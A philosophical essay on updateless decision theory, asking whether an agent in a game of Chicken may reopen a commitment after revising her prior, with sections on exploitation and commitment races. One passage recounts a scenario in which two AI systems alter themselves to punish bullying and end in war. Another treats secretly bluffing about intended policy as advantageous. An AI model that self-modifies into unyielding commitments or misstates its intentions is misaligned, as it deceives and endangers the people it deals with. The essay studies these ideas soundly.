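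On this reading, Alice's commitment to daring doesn't lose its authority when she revises her prior. If 1/4 is the prior she should have had, the commitment never had any authority, and she should have planned to give way even while she believed in 1/20. If 1/20 was right, she should dare even though she now rejects it. For objective Bayesians, everyone has the same ur-prior, so Alice can be wrong about hers. Subjective Bayesians allow ur-priors to differ between people, so they have to explain what makes 1/4 hers if she has never used it. They could say that her ur-prior reflects her considered standards for weighing evidence, which no longer include the hunch.

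Alice may not be sure which prior she should have had. Meacham faces a similar uncertainty when he extends his theory to the coordinated choices of many agents, and he weights each candidate for the objective ur-prior by the agent's current probability that it is the right one. Suppose Alice gives a probability of q to 1/4 being the right prior and 1 − q to 1/20. Always daring is then worth

−10 × [q × 1/4 + (1 − q) × 1/20] = −(0.5 + 2q).

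This is worse than −1 whenever q is above 1/4, so she should swerve even if she thinks there is a 70% chance that the old figure was right. She doesn't have to be confident in her new principle, because a crash is so much worse than swerving.

An ur-prior should contain no evidence, yet Alice reached 1/4 by using what she knows about the processes that produce predictors. Usually this makes no difference. Suppose her ur-prior gives equal probability to worlds where those processes make a quarter of predictors crazy and worlds where they make one in fifty crazy. If her strategy is to give way when she knows that many predictors are crazy and dare when she knows that few are, her expected payoff is −0.6, the average of −1 and −0.2. Her expected payoff is −1 if she always gives way and −1.35 if she always dares.

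Alice knows that she is in a world with many, so she should give way, just as she would if she started from 1/4. She can reason from what she knows because the predictors in each kind of world respond only to what she would do in that kind of world. The same reasoning fails in Omega's coin toss, because what Omega pays after heads depends on what the agent would do after tails.

### A standpoint nobody occupied

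Some defenders of updateless choice ask what an agent would have committed to before knowing whether she would exist. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni objects to giving that standpoint authority, because no earlier self ever held it and wanted to bind the later one.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, an essay on how agents should act on evidence about their own place in the world, makes a similar objection. Its author sees no motivation for an agent to keep deciding as if it were in an earlier standpoint if it made no binding commitment before leaving it. The author compares this with the view that an agent who can commit before Omega's coin toss should commit to paying, but an agent "born into" the problem shouldn't pay. The author concedes that someone who takes ex ante optimality as a bedrock principle isn't mistaken for doing so.

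The objection doesn't affect Alice as described so far. No predictor has moved and she now holds 1/4, so giving way is the better policy from her current standpoint. The objection matters if she revises later and in the other direction. Suppose she starts at 1/4, plans to give way, and adopts a principle that gives 1/20 only after she sees a predictor dare. By the prior she now thinks she should have had, always daring was the best policy, so she should drive on and crash. But she already knew that the predictor had dared when she first held 1/20. Those who find it absurd for her to crash here have a reason to doubt that a merely hypothetical prior has authority.

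### Treating the earlier Alice as someone else

Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* gives a general basis for denying that a person's past views have authority over her present ones. Hedden thinks that rationality applies separately to each time-slice, meaning a person at one moment. He argues that what a person ought to believe now doesn't depend directly on what she believed at other times, and that her beliefs about her own past and future opinions should play the same role as her beliefs about other people's opinions.

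One of Hedden's arguments uses a teletransporter that scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and creates exact copies in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original. Hedden points out that nobody has to settle this to know what the copies ought to believe, because that depends on the evidence each now has. The same argument seems to apply to plans. If Alice had gone through the machine after committing herself to daring, it would be odd if the Los Angeles copy had to work out whether she was Alice before she could know whether to swerve.

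His other argument is that rationality depends on a person's perspective, which consists of her present mental state. Her past opinions matter only if they have left some trace there, such as a memory. This is also why he calls a person's actual starting probabilities "a mere historical accident". He accepts uniqueness, so he thinks a person should always hold the probabilities she gets by conditionalizing the one rational prior on all her current evidence. If that gives Alice 1/4, her history with 1/20 is irrelevant.

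A critic may worry that Alice could then change her mind every hour. Hedden describes a physicist, Fickle Frank, who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics throughout the day without new evidence. If there is only one rational prior, Frank is wrong most of the time, and we can criticise him without a rule about consistency over time. For those who think several priors are rational, Hedden mentions a rule that forbids an agent to plan on abandoning her current probabilities, or to be disposed to do so, but allows her to actually change her mind. That rule would also permit Alice's unplanned revision.

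Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, applies the idea to action. An agent's options are the decisions she can make at that moment, so she can't rationally or irrationally choose a sequence of acts spread over time. DiGiovanni draws the practical conclusion that if someone can really bind her later self, she should do so when it is worthwhile. But merely intending that her later self will do something doesn't oblige that self to do it, just as endorsing a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it.

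On this view Alice may drop her commitment, but it never gave her much reason to dare. Even if she had kept her prior of 1/20, she should swerve when she sees a predictor dare, so she would do no better than a sophisticated chooser. Unless she can bind herself, time-slice rationality rules out always daring, whichever prior she uses. DiGiovanni accepts such losses and attributes them to the earlier self's inability to bind the later one. Anyone who thinks Alice was right to stand by a well-founded plan needs a different argument for letting her reopen a badly founded one.

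Some positions fall in between. Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, agree that there is no general rational pressure for a person's probabilities to cohere over time, but argue that there is in particular cases. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* explains why there seem to be rational norms that apply over time by people's desire to be able to tell a certain kind of story about their lives, which gives them a present reason to act in line with their past.

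If Alice cares about being someone who sticks to her plans, she can include that in her utility. Sticking to her plan would have to be worth more than 1.5 to her for always daring to be the better policy by her new prior, and more than 9 for her to drive on after seeing a predictor dare. It might be worth nothing here, since she could justify the change perfectly well by saying "I changed my plan when I saw that I'd had no basis for it."

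| What has authority over Alice | She keeps 1/20 and sees a predictor dare | She has moved to 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| The commitment itself | She dares | She dares, unless the commitment binds only while she accepts its basis |
| The prior she started with | She dares | She dares |
| The prior she should have had | She dares if 1/20 was right and swerves if 1/4 was | She gives way if 1/4 was right |
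| Nothing earlier, and she can't bind herself | She swerves | She gives way |

### The argument for reopening

An argument that allows Alice to stand by a well-founded plan and reopen a badly founded one would go as follows:

1. Her commitment had authority only because always daring was the best policy ex ante.
2. Always daring was the best policy ex ante only by a prior of 1/20.
3. She has good reason to reject that prior.
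4. A commitment loses its authority when the agent has good reason to reject the only basis for it.

Therefore the commitment has no authority now, and she may choose again.

Many commitments don't get their authority only from having been best ex ante, and promises are the clearest example. Suppose Alice promises to drive her neighbour to hospital every Friday because she guesses that the traffic will be light. He cancels his taxi, and she later decides that her guess had no basis. His reliance on her gives her a reason to drive him that never depended on her guess. Rejecting the guess doesn't release her from the promise, although he can release her.

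Nobody relies on Alice's commitment to dare in this way. A normal predictor responds to her policy, but she has promised it nothing, and it will know if she changes her policy before it moves. If she had told a friend that she would always dare, and he had staked his savings on it, she would owe him some consideration regardless of her prior.

A commitment can also settle a choice in which neither option was best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives John Broome's example of Abraham, whom God has told to sacrifice his son Isaac. If obeying God and saving Isaac are values that can't be weighed against each other, neither option is better. Any authority Abraham's decision has must then come from something other than his having picked the better option, perhaps from his need to settle the matter. Alice's case is different because she had a definite ranking of policies and chose the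 top one.

The next step, that always daring was best only given a prior of 1/20, is too strong, because any prior below 1/10 would have supported the same policy. If Alice rejects 1/20 and her better principle gives 1/15, always daring is worth about −0.67, so she may choose again but should make the same choice, now on a better basis.

Alice has good reason to reject the prior if her hunch came from an unrepresentative set of stories, but not if she only dislikes the prospect of crashing. She might also have good reason to reject 1/20 but nothing definite to replace it with. Hedden suggests that when several ways of weighing simplicity, naturalness and similar virtues are all acceptable, a person should hold the whole set of resulting priors instead of picking one. If Alice's set runs from 1/50 to 1/4, always daring is better on some of these priors and giving way is better on others. Her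 old commitment has then lost its basis, but she has no better policy to adopt. She could reasonably carry on as before for the ordinary reason Bratman gives, that settled plans save trouble.

The last step, that a commitment loses its authority along with its basis, is the most disputable. A law can remain in force even after it becomes clear that the legislature passed it for bad reasons. Perhaps a commitment also gets its authority from being made, and keeps it whatever the agent later thinks of her reasons. But a legislature can repeal its own laws, and in this analogy Alice is the legislature. Her commitment would stand until she reconsidered it, but she could still be free to do so.

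A more serious worry is that the same form of argument would also defeat well-founded commitments. Suppose Alice still accepts 1/20 and sees a predictor dare. She could say that her commitment lost its basis when she learned which type of predictor she faced, because it depended on her not knowing this. If this were right, no updateless agent could stand by any plan against the evidence.

However, if Alice has only seen a predictor dare, she has no reason to reject her prior. She can say that 1/20 was the right figure to plan with and that she has met the one predictor in twenty. She can still think her policy was best ex ante. If she has instead found a fault in her hunch, she can't say this, because always daring was never the best policy ex ante under the prior she now accepts. Anyone who wants to hold her to that policy anyway must explain why the prior she started with should outrank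 the one she now has better grounds for. Replying that plans should ignore later evidence isn't enough, since she can ignore all of it and still prefer to give way.

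## What should an updateless agent do when it revises its prior?

Once Alice has changed her prior, she has to decide whether to judge updateless policies by the old prior or the new one. Macé and colleagues describe two kinds of agent that answer this differently. Both judge policies from the point of view from which they decided to become updateless, which the post calls time 0. They differ in how they respond when they later think of a possibility they missed at time 0.

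A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the new possibility and keeps its plan. This makes it dynamically consistent, but Macé and colleagues think ignoring the possibility is clearly undesirable when the original prior left out something important. It can also leave the agent without instructions, as when someone playing a board game plans a move and then discovers a rule that forbids it. Macé and colleagues suggest that the agent could be open-minded in those cases only, or follow the permitted policy closest to the one it intended.

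An open-minded agent revises its prior and then chooses its policy again. It has open-minded priors if, whenever its awareness grows, it adopts the prior it now thinks it should have had at time 0 over all the possibilities it has since become aware of. Macé and colleagues define a standard called ex-ante optimal open-minded updatelessness. An agent meets it up to a given point in its history if, each time its awareness grew, it adopted an open-minded prior and began following the policy that was best by that prior, judged from time 0, among the policies consistent with what it had already done.

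### Alice thinks of crazy predictors too late

In the original version of the example, Alice plans always to dare, and crazy predictors occur to her only when she sees the predictor dare. (She might instead suspect that the predictor swerved and her senses deceived her, but the example sets this aside.)

Her policy now has to cover three situations, because her action can depend on what has occurred to her as well as on what she has seen. She may see the predictor swerve, she may see it dare and not think of crazy predictors, or she may see it dare and think of them. She plans to dare in the first two, so only the third is undecided. If she would dare there too, a normal predictor swerves and she never thinks of crazy predictors. If she would swerve there, a normal predictor dares, because it predicts that daring will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve.

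Judged from time 0, daring in all three situations is worth −10p, where p is the prior Alice now thinks she should have given to crazy predictors. Swerving once she has thought of them is worth −1. An open-minded Alice therefore swerves if p is above 1/10 and dares if it is below. A closed-minded Alice dares either way, as if crazy predictors didn't exist.

A normal predictor can profit from this by daring so that Alice thinks. Macé and colleagues also define a variant that does not revise its policy when revising would let others exploit it, but they prefer the ex ante optimal version.

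### From new possibilities to new principles

In the version where Alice replaces her hunch, she always knew about crazy predictors, so the 2023 definition doesn't apply to her. But the original idea also covered revision through "philosophy". Clifton adds in *All of JesseClifton's Comments + Replies* that such revision would let an agent adopt an objective prior, if one turned out to exist.

An extended definition has to be a reconstruction, since the 2023 post doesn't contain one. A natural version keeps both steps and changes what sets them off. Each time an agent finds good reason to replace its principle for priors, it should

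1. adopt the prior that the new principle would have given it at time 0, over the possibilities it is now aware of; and
2. begin to follow the policy that is best by that prior, among those that match what it has done so far.

The 2023 definition has no equivalent of the words "good reason". An agent doesn't need a reason to think of a new possibility, but it does need one to change its principle, since otherwise it could reopen any commitment on a whim. The reference to time 0 stays because the agent is still updateless. It uses the new principle to work out what prior it should have started with, and it ranks the policies without using what it has observed since then.

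### Revising in both directions

Suppose the predictor foresees any change of principle that Alice will make before she acts. A normal predictor then responds to what she will eventually do, even if she is planning something else when it moves.

Suppose the agent starts with a 1/20 probability that the predictor is crazy and a policy of always daring, then raises that probability to 1/4. The value of daring falls from −0.5 to −2.5, so she switches to swerving. A normal predictor foresees this and dares. A crazy predictor also dares, so she can't tell from the dare which type she faces, and her probability that it is crazy stays at 1/4. She swerves and gets −1.

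Alice's swerving doesn't show that she is updateless, because an agent that simply follows its evidence would also swerve. The two agents act differently when she revises in the other direction. Suppose she starts at 1/4, with a policy of swerving, and sees the predictor dare. Before moving, she finds a fault in the principle that gave her 1/4 and adopts one that gives 1/20. The value of daring rises from −2.5 to −0.5. Since she hasn't moved yet, both policies are still available, and under the extended definition she should dare.

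A normal predictor would have foreseen this and swerved. This one drove on, so Alice can infer that it is crazy. She drives on anyway and gets −10, when swerving would have given her −1.

| What kind of agent sees the predictor dare | It has gone from 1/20 to 1/4 | It has gone from 1/4 to 1/20 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded and updateless | dares | swerves |
| Open-minded and updateless | swerves | dares |
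| Chooses by its updated probabilities | swerves | swerves |

Reopening a commitment is therefore different from updating on evidence. If reopening her commitment meant in effect updating on the evidence, Alice would never drive at a predictor she knew to be crazy.

If Alice made an exception that let her swerve when she changes her principle after the predictor has dared, normal predictors would foresee it and dare. To make them swerve, she has to accept the crash, just as the Alice who held 1/20 all along did.

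This defence won't persuade people who deny authority to a standpoint that the agent never occupied. Because Alice didn't hold 1/20 all along, she can't say that she accepted the risk beforehand, only that she should have. That is a weaker thing to tell herself just before a collision. But nobody can suspect her of finding fault with her old principle to escape an unpleasant commitment, because she had every motive to keep that principle.

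The result also depends heavily on the predictor's foresight. An otherwise normal predictor that knew Alice's old plan and missed the coming revision would dare by mistake, and so would count as crazy. Suppose one predictor in twenty is crazy by nature, and a fraction m of the rest would miss a change of principle. If Alice is going to revise after the predictor has moved, daring is worth

−10 × (1/20 + 19/20 × m).

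This is worse than −1 when m is above 1/19. If one in ten of the otherwise normal predictors would miss the revision, daring is worth −1.45 and Alice should swerve after all. Predicting which arguments people will come to accept is presumably harder than predicting whether they will keep to a plan, so in less idealised cases Alice will seldom have to crash because of a late revision.

### Which consistency survives

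An open-minded Alice is dynamically inconsistent when she changes her principle. Under her old prior of 1/20 she wanted her later self to dare, but under her new prior of 1/4 she no longer does. The two priors rank the same two policies in opposite orders, so no form of updatelessness could both prevent this inconsistency and let her act on the new prior.

She remains consistent as long as she keeps the same principle and thinks of no new possibilities. While she holds 1/20, she prefers daring both before and after the predictor moves, and while she holds 1/4, she prefers giving way at both times. This is because if a policy was the best available to her at time 0, and she has followed it so far, it is still available and still the best by the same prior.

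Most of the advantage of being updateless comes from this narrower consistency. A normal predictor swerves for an Alice who holds 1/20 because seeing a dare won't change her plan. If she would revise her prior only on finding a fault in her principle, and she won't find one before she acts, the predictor has the same reason to swerve as it would for a closed-minded Alice.

Whether the narrower consistency is enough depends on why someone wants dynamic consistency. It is enough if the purpose is to stop evidence from undoing a plan that already took that evidence into account. Alice's plan at 1/20 covered what to do about a dare from the predictor, but it didn't take into account the new principle or the possibility that 1/20 would turn out to be groundless. Someone who wants dynamic consistency so that other people can rely on an agent's announcements will be less satisfied, since those people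 may care that the plan changed and not why.

### Second and third revisions

Alice may come to reject her new principle too. Suppose she moves from 1/20 to 1/4, then finds that she had misunderstood the processes that produce predictors and settles on a principle that gives 1/15. Later, she adopts indifference and moves to 1/2. By the extended definition, she each time evaluates policies from time 0 using her latest prior, so she should dare at 1/15 and give way at 1/2. She doesn't adjust her old prior or average it with the new one. Two agents with the same principle, the same awareness and the same past acts should therefore follow the same policy, whatever each of them used to believe.

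In a single game with a predictor that foresees everything, only the principle she holds when she acts matters. If she goes from 1/20 to 1/4 and back before she acts, the result is the same as if she had never changed.

In a long series of games, wavering does worse than keeping to the right policy. Suppose Alice changes principle before every game, so that she dares in half of them and gives way in the other half. Judged by a prior of 1/20, she averages −0.75 per game, compared with −0.5 if she always dared. Judged by a prior of 1/4, she averages −1.75, compared with −1 if she always gave way. By either prior, she still does better than if she had kept to the wrong policy throughout. A closed-minded agent avoids the loss from wavering but risks the larger loss from never correcting a mistake.

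Requiring a good reason for each revision should prevent most of this. To move from 1/20 to 1/4, Alice needs a criticism of her hunch, and to move back she needs to find a flaw in that criticism. That can happen once or twice in an honest inquiry, but if it happens before every game, she probably isn't responding to reasons. She might then think she would do better to stop revising and bind herself to one policy. Clifton argues that the open-minded standard can recommend this if she knows of specific ways that staying open-minded would harm her. Macé and colleagues likewise say that meeting their standard so far doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep meeting it.

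### What earlier acts leave behind

By the time Alice revises her prior, she may already have acted on the old one. Suppose that, before the predictor moves, she could buy an airbag for 0.4 that would raise the payoff of a crash from −10 to −4. Buying it and always daring is worth −0.4 − 4p.

| Policy | p = 1/20 | p = 1/8 |
|---|---|---|
| No airbag, always dare | −0.5 | −1.25 |
| Airbag, always dare | −0.6 | −0.9 |
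| No airbag, give way | −1 | −1 |

With a prior of 1/20, Alice doesn't buy the airbag because it isn't worth the money. If she then revises her prior to 1/8, the best policy from time 0 would have been to buy the airbag and dare, but she can no longer buy one. She should therefore give way, which is the best policy consistent with what she has already done. An Alice who had held 1/8 from the beginning would have bought the airbag and would now be daring. The two Alices have the same prior but should act differently because one of them has already acted on a different prior.

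Her earlier act removes some policies from the list but doesn't count in favour of any that remain. The same is true if she made the opposite mistake. Suppose she bought the airbag when p was 1/8 and then adopts indifference, which gives p = 1/2. Daring with the airbag is now worth −2.4 and giving way is worth −1.4. She has spent the 0.4 either way, so it gives her no reason to use the airbag.

The definition treats Alice's past actions differently from her observations. She has to accept that she didn't buy the airbag, but after seeing a predictor dare, she still evaluates her policies as though it might have swerved. A critic could call this uneven, but the definition limits her to available policies so that she gets an instruction she can carry out. If she hasn't bought an airbag, she can't follow a policy that begins with buying one. She can still follow the policy of daring after seeing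 what the predictor did, because her observations don't make any policy impossible to carry out.

Earlier acts can also create obligations, which, like Alice's promise to her neighbour, don't depend on the prior behind them. Suppose that while Alice held 1/4, she told two passengers she would give way to a daring predictor, and they got into the car on that understanding. She then moves to 1/20, and daring becomes the better policy for her. She owes it to the passengers not to drive them into a crash they never agreed to risk, or at least to let them out first. When she calculates expected utility, she can represent the obligation by lowering the value of a crash with passengers aboard, or by ruling out the policies that would wrong them before she compares the rest.

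### Trusting one's own prior

A closed-minded agent can answer that it has no prior to trust except its own. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* attributes this reply to an imaginary critic who holds that an agent's prior is the most accurate description of reality it can give. With her prior of 1/20, Alice expects to lose half a unit per game if she plans to give way. On the critic's view, she has no reason to give up something she values because of a number she considers wrong.

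Some objections to closed-mindedness don't apply when an agent revises a principle. Alice's prior of 1/20 didn't leave out any relevant possibility, and her old policy still specifies what she should do, since she has learned of no new rules. An agent that refuses to change its principle has a complete model of the game, unlike a closed-minded agent that has missed something, so the dispute is only about how much weight to give each possibility.

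But the reply leaves unclear which prior is the agent's own. Before Alice revised her prior, it was 1/20. Now it is 1/4, and by that prior she expects to lose 1.5 per game by always daring. If the reply means that she should trust the prior she has now, it supports giving way. It supports daring only if it means that she should trust the prior she had at time 0, whatever she has concluded about it since. That is a stronger claim than that an agent can't see beyond its own opinions, because Alice has already seen what was wrong with her earlier prior.

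The economist Robin Hanson makes a stronger claim against the closed-minded reply. According to *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, he considers people whose priors differ because of their genes. The rules of inheritance are random and treat siblings alike, so a woman who inherited one prior could equally have inherited her brother's. Hanson argues that she can't recognise this and also keep her own prior. If he is right, Alice could reopen her commitment merely on learning that she had inherited her hunch at random.

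This argument proves more than Alice needs, and the obvious objection is that if her prior and her brother's are both products of chance, she gains nothing by swapping one questionable number for another. But her complaint about unrepresentative stories gives her a reason to distrust 1/20 in particular.

Macé and colleagues argue, for the case of new possibilities, that an agent has to change its policy if it endorses its revised prior and finds policies that are suboptimal ex ante unacceptable. The same argument applies to Alice's case. To remain closed-minded, she must deny one of the two conditions. She can say that she doesn't really endorse 1/4, but then she hasn't revised her principle, and the question of reopening her commitments doesn't arise. Or she can say that she cares about doing well by the prior she happened to start with. That position is coherent, but it is hard to see why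 anyone who shared her low opinion of that prior would want to adopt it.

### Priors for mathematical claims

Both steps of the extended definition assume that there is a prior the agent should have had. Macé and colleagues treat a theory of how to set priors as an input to their model, and say they leave aside, among other issues, how to set them for logical and mathematical claims. One reader of the post objected that these issues should be addressed first because so much depends on them.

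The objection is strongest for an agent like the one in Omega's coin toss. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a variant in which Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin. Suppose Omega asks the agent for $100 if the digit is odd, and pays it $10,000 if the digit is even and the agent would have handed over the $100 had it been odd. The agent has calculated that the digit is odd, but it wants to use the prior it should have had before calculating it.

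Under one principle, an ideal reasoner is certain of every mathematical truth, so the agent should have given "even" a probability of 0, and a policy of paying is worth −$100. Under another, the agent should treat odd and even as equally probable before a calculation, which makes paying worth $4,950. Paying is better whenever the prior for "even" is above 1/101, so the agent needs only a rough estimate of the right prior. But telling the agent to use the prior it should have had doesn't give it one, because the two principles differ on what that prior is.

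Macé and colleagues thought newly discovered principles might matter most for priors like these, so the definition may help least where they most wanted it to. But this isn't an argument for closed-mindedness, because a closed-minded agent also needs a prior for the digit and can't improve it if it picked a poor one at time 0.

Alice's case depends much less on the answer. She may have had to calculate the figure of 1/4 from the processes that produce predictors, and could have been unsure of the result beforehand. But the predictors she meets respond to what she will do given the actual result, and none rewards her for what she would have done given a different one. She can therefore use the result without first deciding how probable it was.

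## Can others exploit an agent that reopens its commitments?

So far, the predictor has only foreseen Alice's revisions. If it knows what would make her revise her prior, it can also provoke a revision that benefits it. Macé and colleagues show how this could happen in the version of Chicken where she hasn't yet thought of crazy predictors.

### Daring to make Alice think

By daring, a normal predictor makes Alice think of crazy predictors. If she concludes that she should have given them a prior of 1/4, she swerves and gets −1. If she had never thought of them, the normal predictor would have swerved and she would have got 0.

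Macé and colleagues call an agent awareness growth-exploitable if its way of choosing policies allows this in some game, for some priors and some type of adversary. Two conditions must hold:

1. That type of adversary does best by making the agent aware of something new.
2. Against that type, the policy the agent now considers best has a lower expected utility than the one it considered best before.

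The agent evaluates both policies using its new view of the game. Against a normal predictor, giving way is worth −1 and always daring is worth 0, so others can exploit Alice.

An exploitable agent can still do better on average by revising, because the comparison covers only one type of opponent. If one predictor in four is crazy, Alice loses 1 against each of the other three but saves 9 against the crazy one. A bookmaker who knows of a planned revision profits whatever happens, whereas a normal predictor profits from Alice only if she meets one.

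Macé and colleagues also define an unexploitable kind of open-mindedness. Such an agent revises its policy unless revising would make it exploitable. In that case, it accepts only policies that it accepted before its awareness grew. If it occurs to Alice that a bridge on her route might be icy, she can change her route, because ice doesn't respond to her plans. But if it occurs to her that a predictor might be crazy, she has to go on daring.

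When p is above 1/10, no policy in this game is both unexploitable and best ex ante. Alice would like to dare against normal predictors and give way to crazy ones, but she sees the same move from both, so she has to respond to both the same way. More generally, the two standards can conflict when an adversary can reveal information that changes the agent's policy in the adversary's favour. The change may harm the agent whenever the adversary reveals the information, yet still be best across all cases. If p is below 1/10, always daring meets both standards.

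Macé and colleagues prefer the ex ante optimal version because they think the unexploitable version gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. Suppose Alice comes to think that 99 predictors in 100 are crazy. The unexploitable version still requires her to dare, which has an expected value of −9.9. She avoids a loss of 1 against one predictor in a hundred but crashes into the other 99. This problem can arise in practice, because a crazy predictor's own dare will make her aware that such predictors exist.

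### The race to commit

An exploitable agent might want to commit itself before anyone can influence it, but so might everyone else. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care whether someone's bad behaviour created their present options. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough reputation to lose. An agent that commits first can therefore control much of what the others do. An agent counts as first if it commits before learning of the others' commitments, even if they committed earlier.

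All these agents would benefit if everyone thought longer before committing, but each has a reason to hurry. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. They use different formulas for a fair division, so each regards some of the other's reasonable demands as bullying. When they meet years later, they go to war and neither can back down. Kokotajlo wasn't certain that commitment races were a big problem, but he recalled that he had once resolved to be updateless from then on and was later glad that he hadn't been able to bind himself.

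Being open-minded seems to reduce the pressure. An agent that commits early can keep thinking, because it will follow the policy that is best by the prior it later thinks it should have had. A co-author of the 2023 post called this the proposal's main benefit.

In the same discussion, Kokotajlo doubted that it would end the race. If agents revise their priors whenever they think of new possibilities, they will try to influence one another's revisions. One might commit to a strange strategy nobody had considered. Once the others noticed, they would add that strategy to their reconstructed priors, give it a substantial probability, and do what it rewarded. Agents would then race to impose such strategies on each other. He accepted that a reconstructed prior is probably harder to influence than ordinary updated beliefs, since an act the prior already covers doesn't change it.

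The author replied that reopening commitments only gives others an incentive to make the agent aware of things it would have wanted to know about beforehand. If Alice had known about crazy predictors from the start and given them a prior of 1/4, she would have planned to give way, and normal predictors would have taken advantage of that too. Thinking of crazy predictors late leaves her no worse off than if she had known about them from the start.

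Kokotajlo answered that an ordinary victim of threats could say the same. Someone who gives in to threats would have wanted to give in from the beginning if he had known that one was coming. But the author's claim was about what Alice would have wanted if she had known that crazy predictors were possible, not if she had known that she would meet one.

This difference limits what an opponent can achieve by behaving strangely. Suppose Alice had never thought of oaths before meeting a predictor that has sworn to dare. If she should have given such predictors a prior of 1/50, she dares even against one that has just sworn. If the predictor swore only because it expected her to give way, she should count it as normal, because it was responding to her policy and wouldn't have sworn against someone sure to dare.

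*Open-minded updatelessness* counts a predictor as crazy if it bound itself without considering Alice's policy. Binding oneself blindly is more advantageous when more of the agents one might meet are likely to give way. Each agent may be right to give way, given how many blind committers there are, but together the agents who give way make blind commitment more attractive. The paper's reply defends Alice's choice in a single game, but the race to commit can continue.

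*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, is more optimistic. It argues that agents which refuse all negotiation have no power in bargains where the parties only reason about each other from a distance. On this view, such agents are either as stupid as rocks or were created by more intelligent beings who had already committed, and others will bargain with those creators instead. Alice can use part of this argument. If someone built a reckless driver because she gives way, she should treat its maker as a normal predictor, though she will still crash if she dares and the maker misjudged her.

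### Arguments chosen by an opponent

The author's reply applies less clearly when Alice revises a principle. Suppose she still holds 1/20, and a normal predictor knows an argument that would persuade her to move to 1/4. If it presents the argument and then dares, she gives way. She loses the same amount, although this case doesn't meet the 2023 definition of exploitability because she hasn't become aware of a new type of predictor.

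If the argument is sound, the reply still works, because she would have wanted to hear the argument before she made her plan. But an unsound argument can also persuade her. If the right prior was 1/20 all along, the predictor has persuaded her to replace a policy worth −0.5 with one worth −1.

A predictor can also mislead her with sound arguments by choosing which ones to present. Suppose it points out that stories leave out many crazy predictors, which raises her prior to 1/4, but doesn't mention that crazy predictors tend to destroy themselves in crashes, which would have lowered it to 1/15. Ex ante, she would have wanted to learn both facts, but not only one of them.

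The same trick works with new possibilities. An opponent could tell Alice about predictors that always dare at first without mentioning that some of them turn aside at the last moment. Suppose she gives such predictors a prior of 1/4, but four in five of them would turn aside. Daring then has only a 1/20 probability of a crash, so she should dare, but she won't know this if she hasn't heard that some turn aside. So the reply needs a qualification even for awareness growth, because others have an incentive to show her things she would have wanted to know, but not all of them.

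Alice can allow for this by considering how the argument reached her. Let r be the probability that an argument for moving from 1/20 to 1/4 is sound, and suppose that 1/20 is right if it isn't. She should give way if r is above 1/4, just as when she was unsure which of the two priors she should have had. An argument from a disinterested friend could easily pass this test. But suppose an opponent would have found something persuasive to say whether or not 1/4 was right. Unless she can check the argument herself, she learns nothing from being persuaded, and r should stay at the probability she already gave to better reflection supporting 1/4. If that was 10%, she should go on daring.

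She may have an even simpler defence. If only normal predictors try to persuade her, she can plan to dare against any predictor that has argued with her. She does no worse against crazy predictors, and normal ones no longer gain by arguing. She couldn't respond this way to daring alone, because both types dare. The defence fails if crazy predictors also argue, as those bound by an earlier commitment might, or if a normal predictor gets someone else to pass on its argument.

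### What makes a commitment believable

One reader of the 2023 post objected that in ordinary Chicken, any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. If Alice can back out, a rational opponent can commit in the meantime and force her to back out. A co-author replied that Alice does lose value to those who exploit her, but still maximises expected utility by the prior she thinks she should have had. This is a good answer once she has reason to revise, but opponents may respond to the possibility that she will revise even when her prior is sound.

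It would suit Alice to seem closed-minded without being so. Suppose, unlike in the original game, that a normal predictor sees only what she announces. She announces that she will always dare but secretly plans to give way if the predictor dares. Normal predictors believe her and swerve, so she dares and gets 0. Crazy predictors dare, so she gives way and gets −1. Her expected utility is

(1 − p) × 0 + p × (−1) = −p.

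| What Alice announces | What she does if the predictor dares | Expected utility | p = 1/20 | p = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She will always dare | She dares | −10p | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| She will give way | She gives way | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| She will always dare | She gives way | −p | −0.05 | −0.25 |

For any p between 0 and 1, the bluff is better than either honest policy. Alice would therefore make the same announcement whether she held 1/20 or 1/4, if she expected people to believe it. A sensible predictor learns nothing from the announcement and will look for other evidence of what she will do.

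The bluff remains attractive even if it sometimes fails. If a normal predictor detects it with probability d, the bluff is worth −[p + (1 − p)d]. When p is 1/20, bluffing is better than always daring if d is below 9/19, or about 47%. In the original game d is 1, because the predictor knows her real policy, so bluffing is worth −1, the same as openly giving way. Kokotajlo likewise thought bluffing impossible where others can observe an agent's thoughts.

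A commitment that Alice can reopen looks much like this bluff from outside. If she says she will dare unless she finds a fault in her prior, an opponent may suspect that she will find one when she needs it. Even if she is honest, normal predictors that disbelieve her will dare by mistake, as do predictors that miss a coming revision. At 1/20, she can tolerate at most one such mistake in nineteen.

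But a commitment can deter others without being unbreakable. Suppose the predictor's payoffs mirror Alice's, so that it loses 1 by swerving when she dares and 10 in a crash. It can't foresee her choice exactly, but it knows the chance f that she will have switched to giving way by the time she moves. If it dares, it expects −10(1 − f), which is worse than −1 whenever f is below 9/10. The predictor should therefore swerve even if there is a 50% chance that she has changed her mind.

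How well Alice deters the predictor depends on how likely she is to give way *if the predictor dares*. How often she reopens her commitments matters less than whether an opponent can cause her to do so. She can deter predictors well even if she often revises her principles at home, as long as she never does so because of a dare. But if she always finds a fault in them when a car is coming towards her, she can't deter predictors at all, even if she hardly ever revises her principles otherwise.

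Macé and colleagues suggest that a closed-minded policy may be easier for others to simulate than an open-minded one, and so a more effective commitment. An opponent can predict a closed-minded agent from its plan alone, but to predict an open-minded agent, the opponent must also work out what will occur to the agent and which arguments it will accept. An agent might therefore want to make itself visibly closed-minded. Macé and colleagues add that it might also do so because open-mindedness may require more computation, or because it expects open-mindedness to lead it to beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse.

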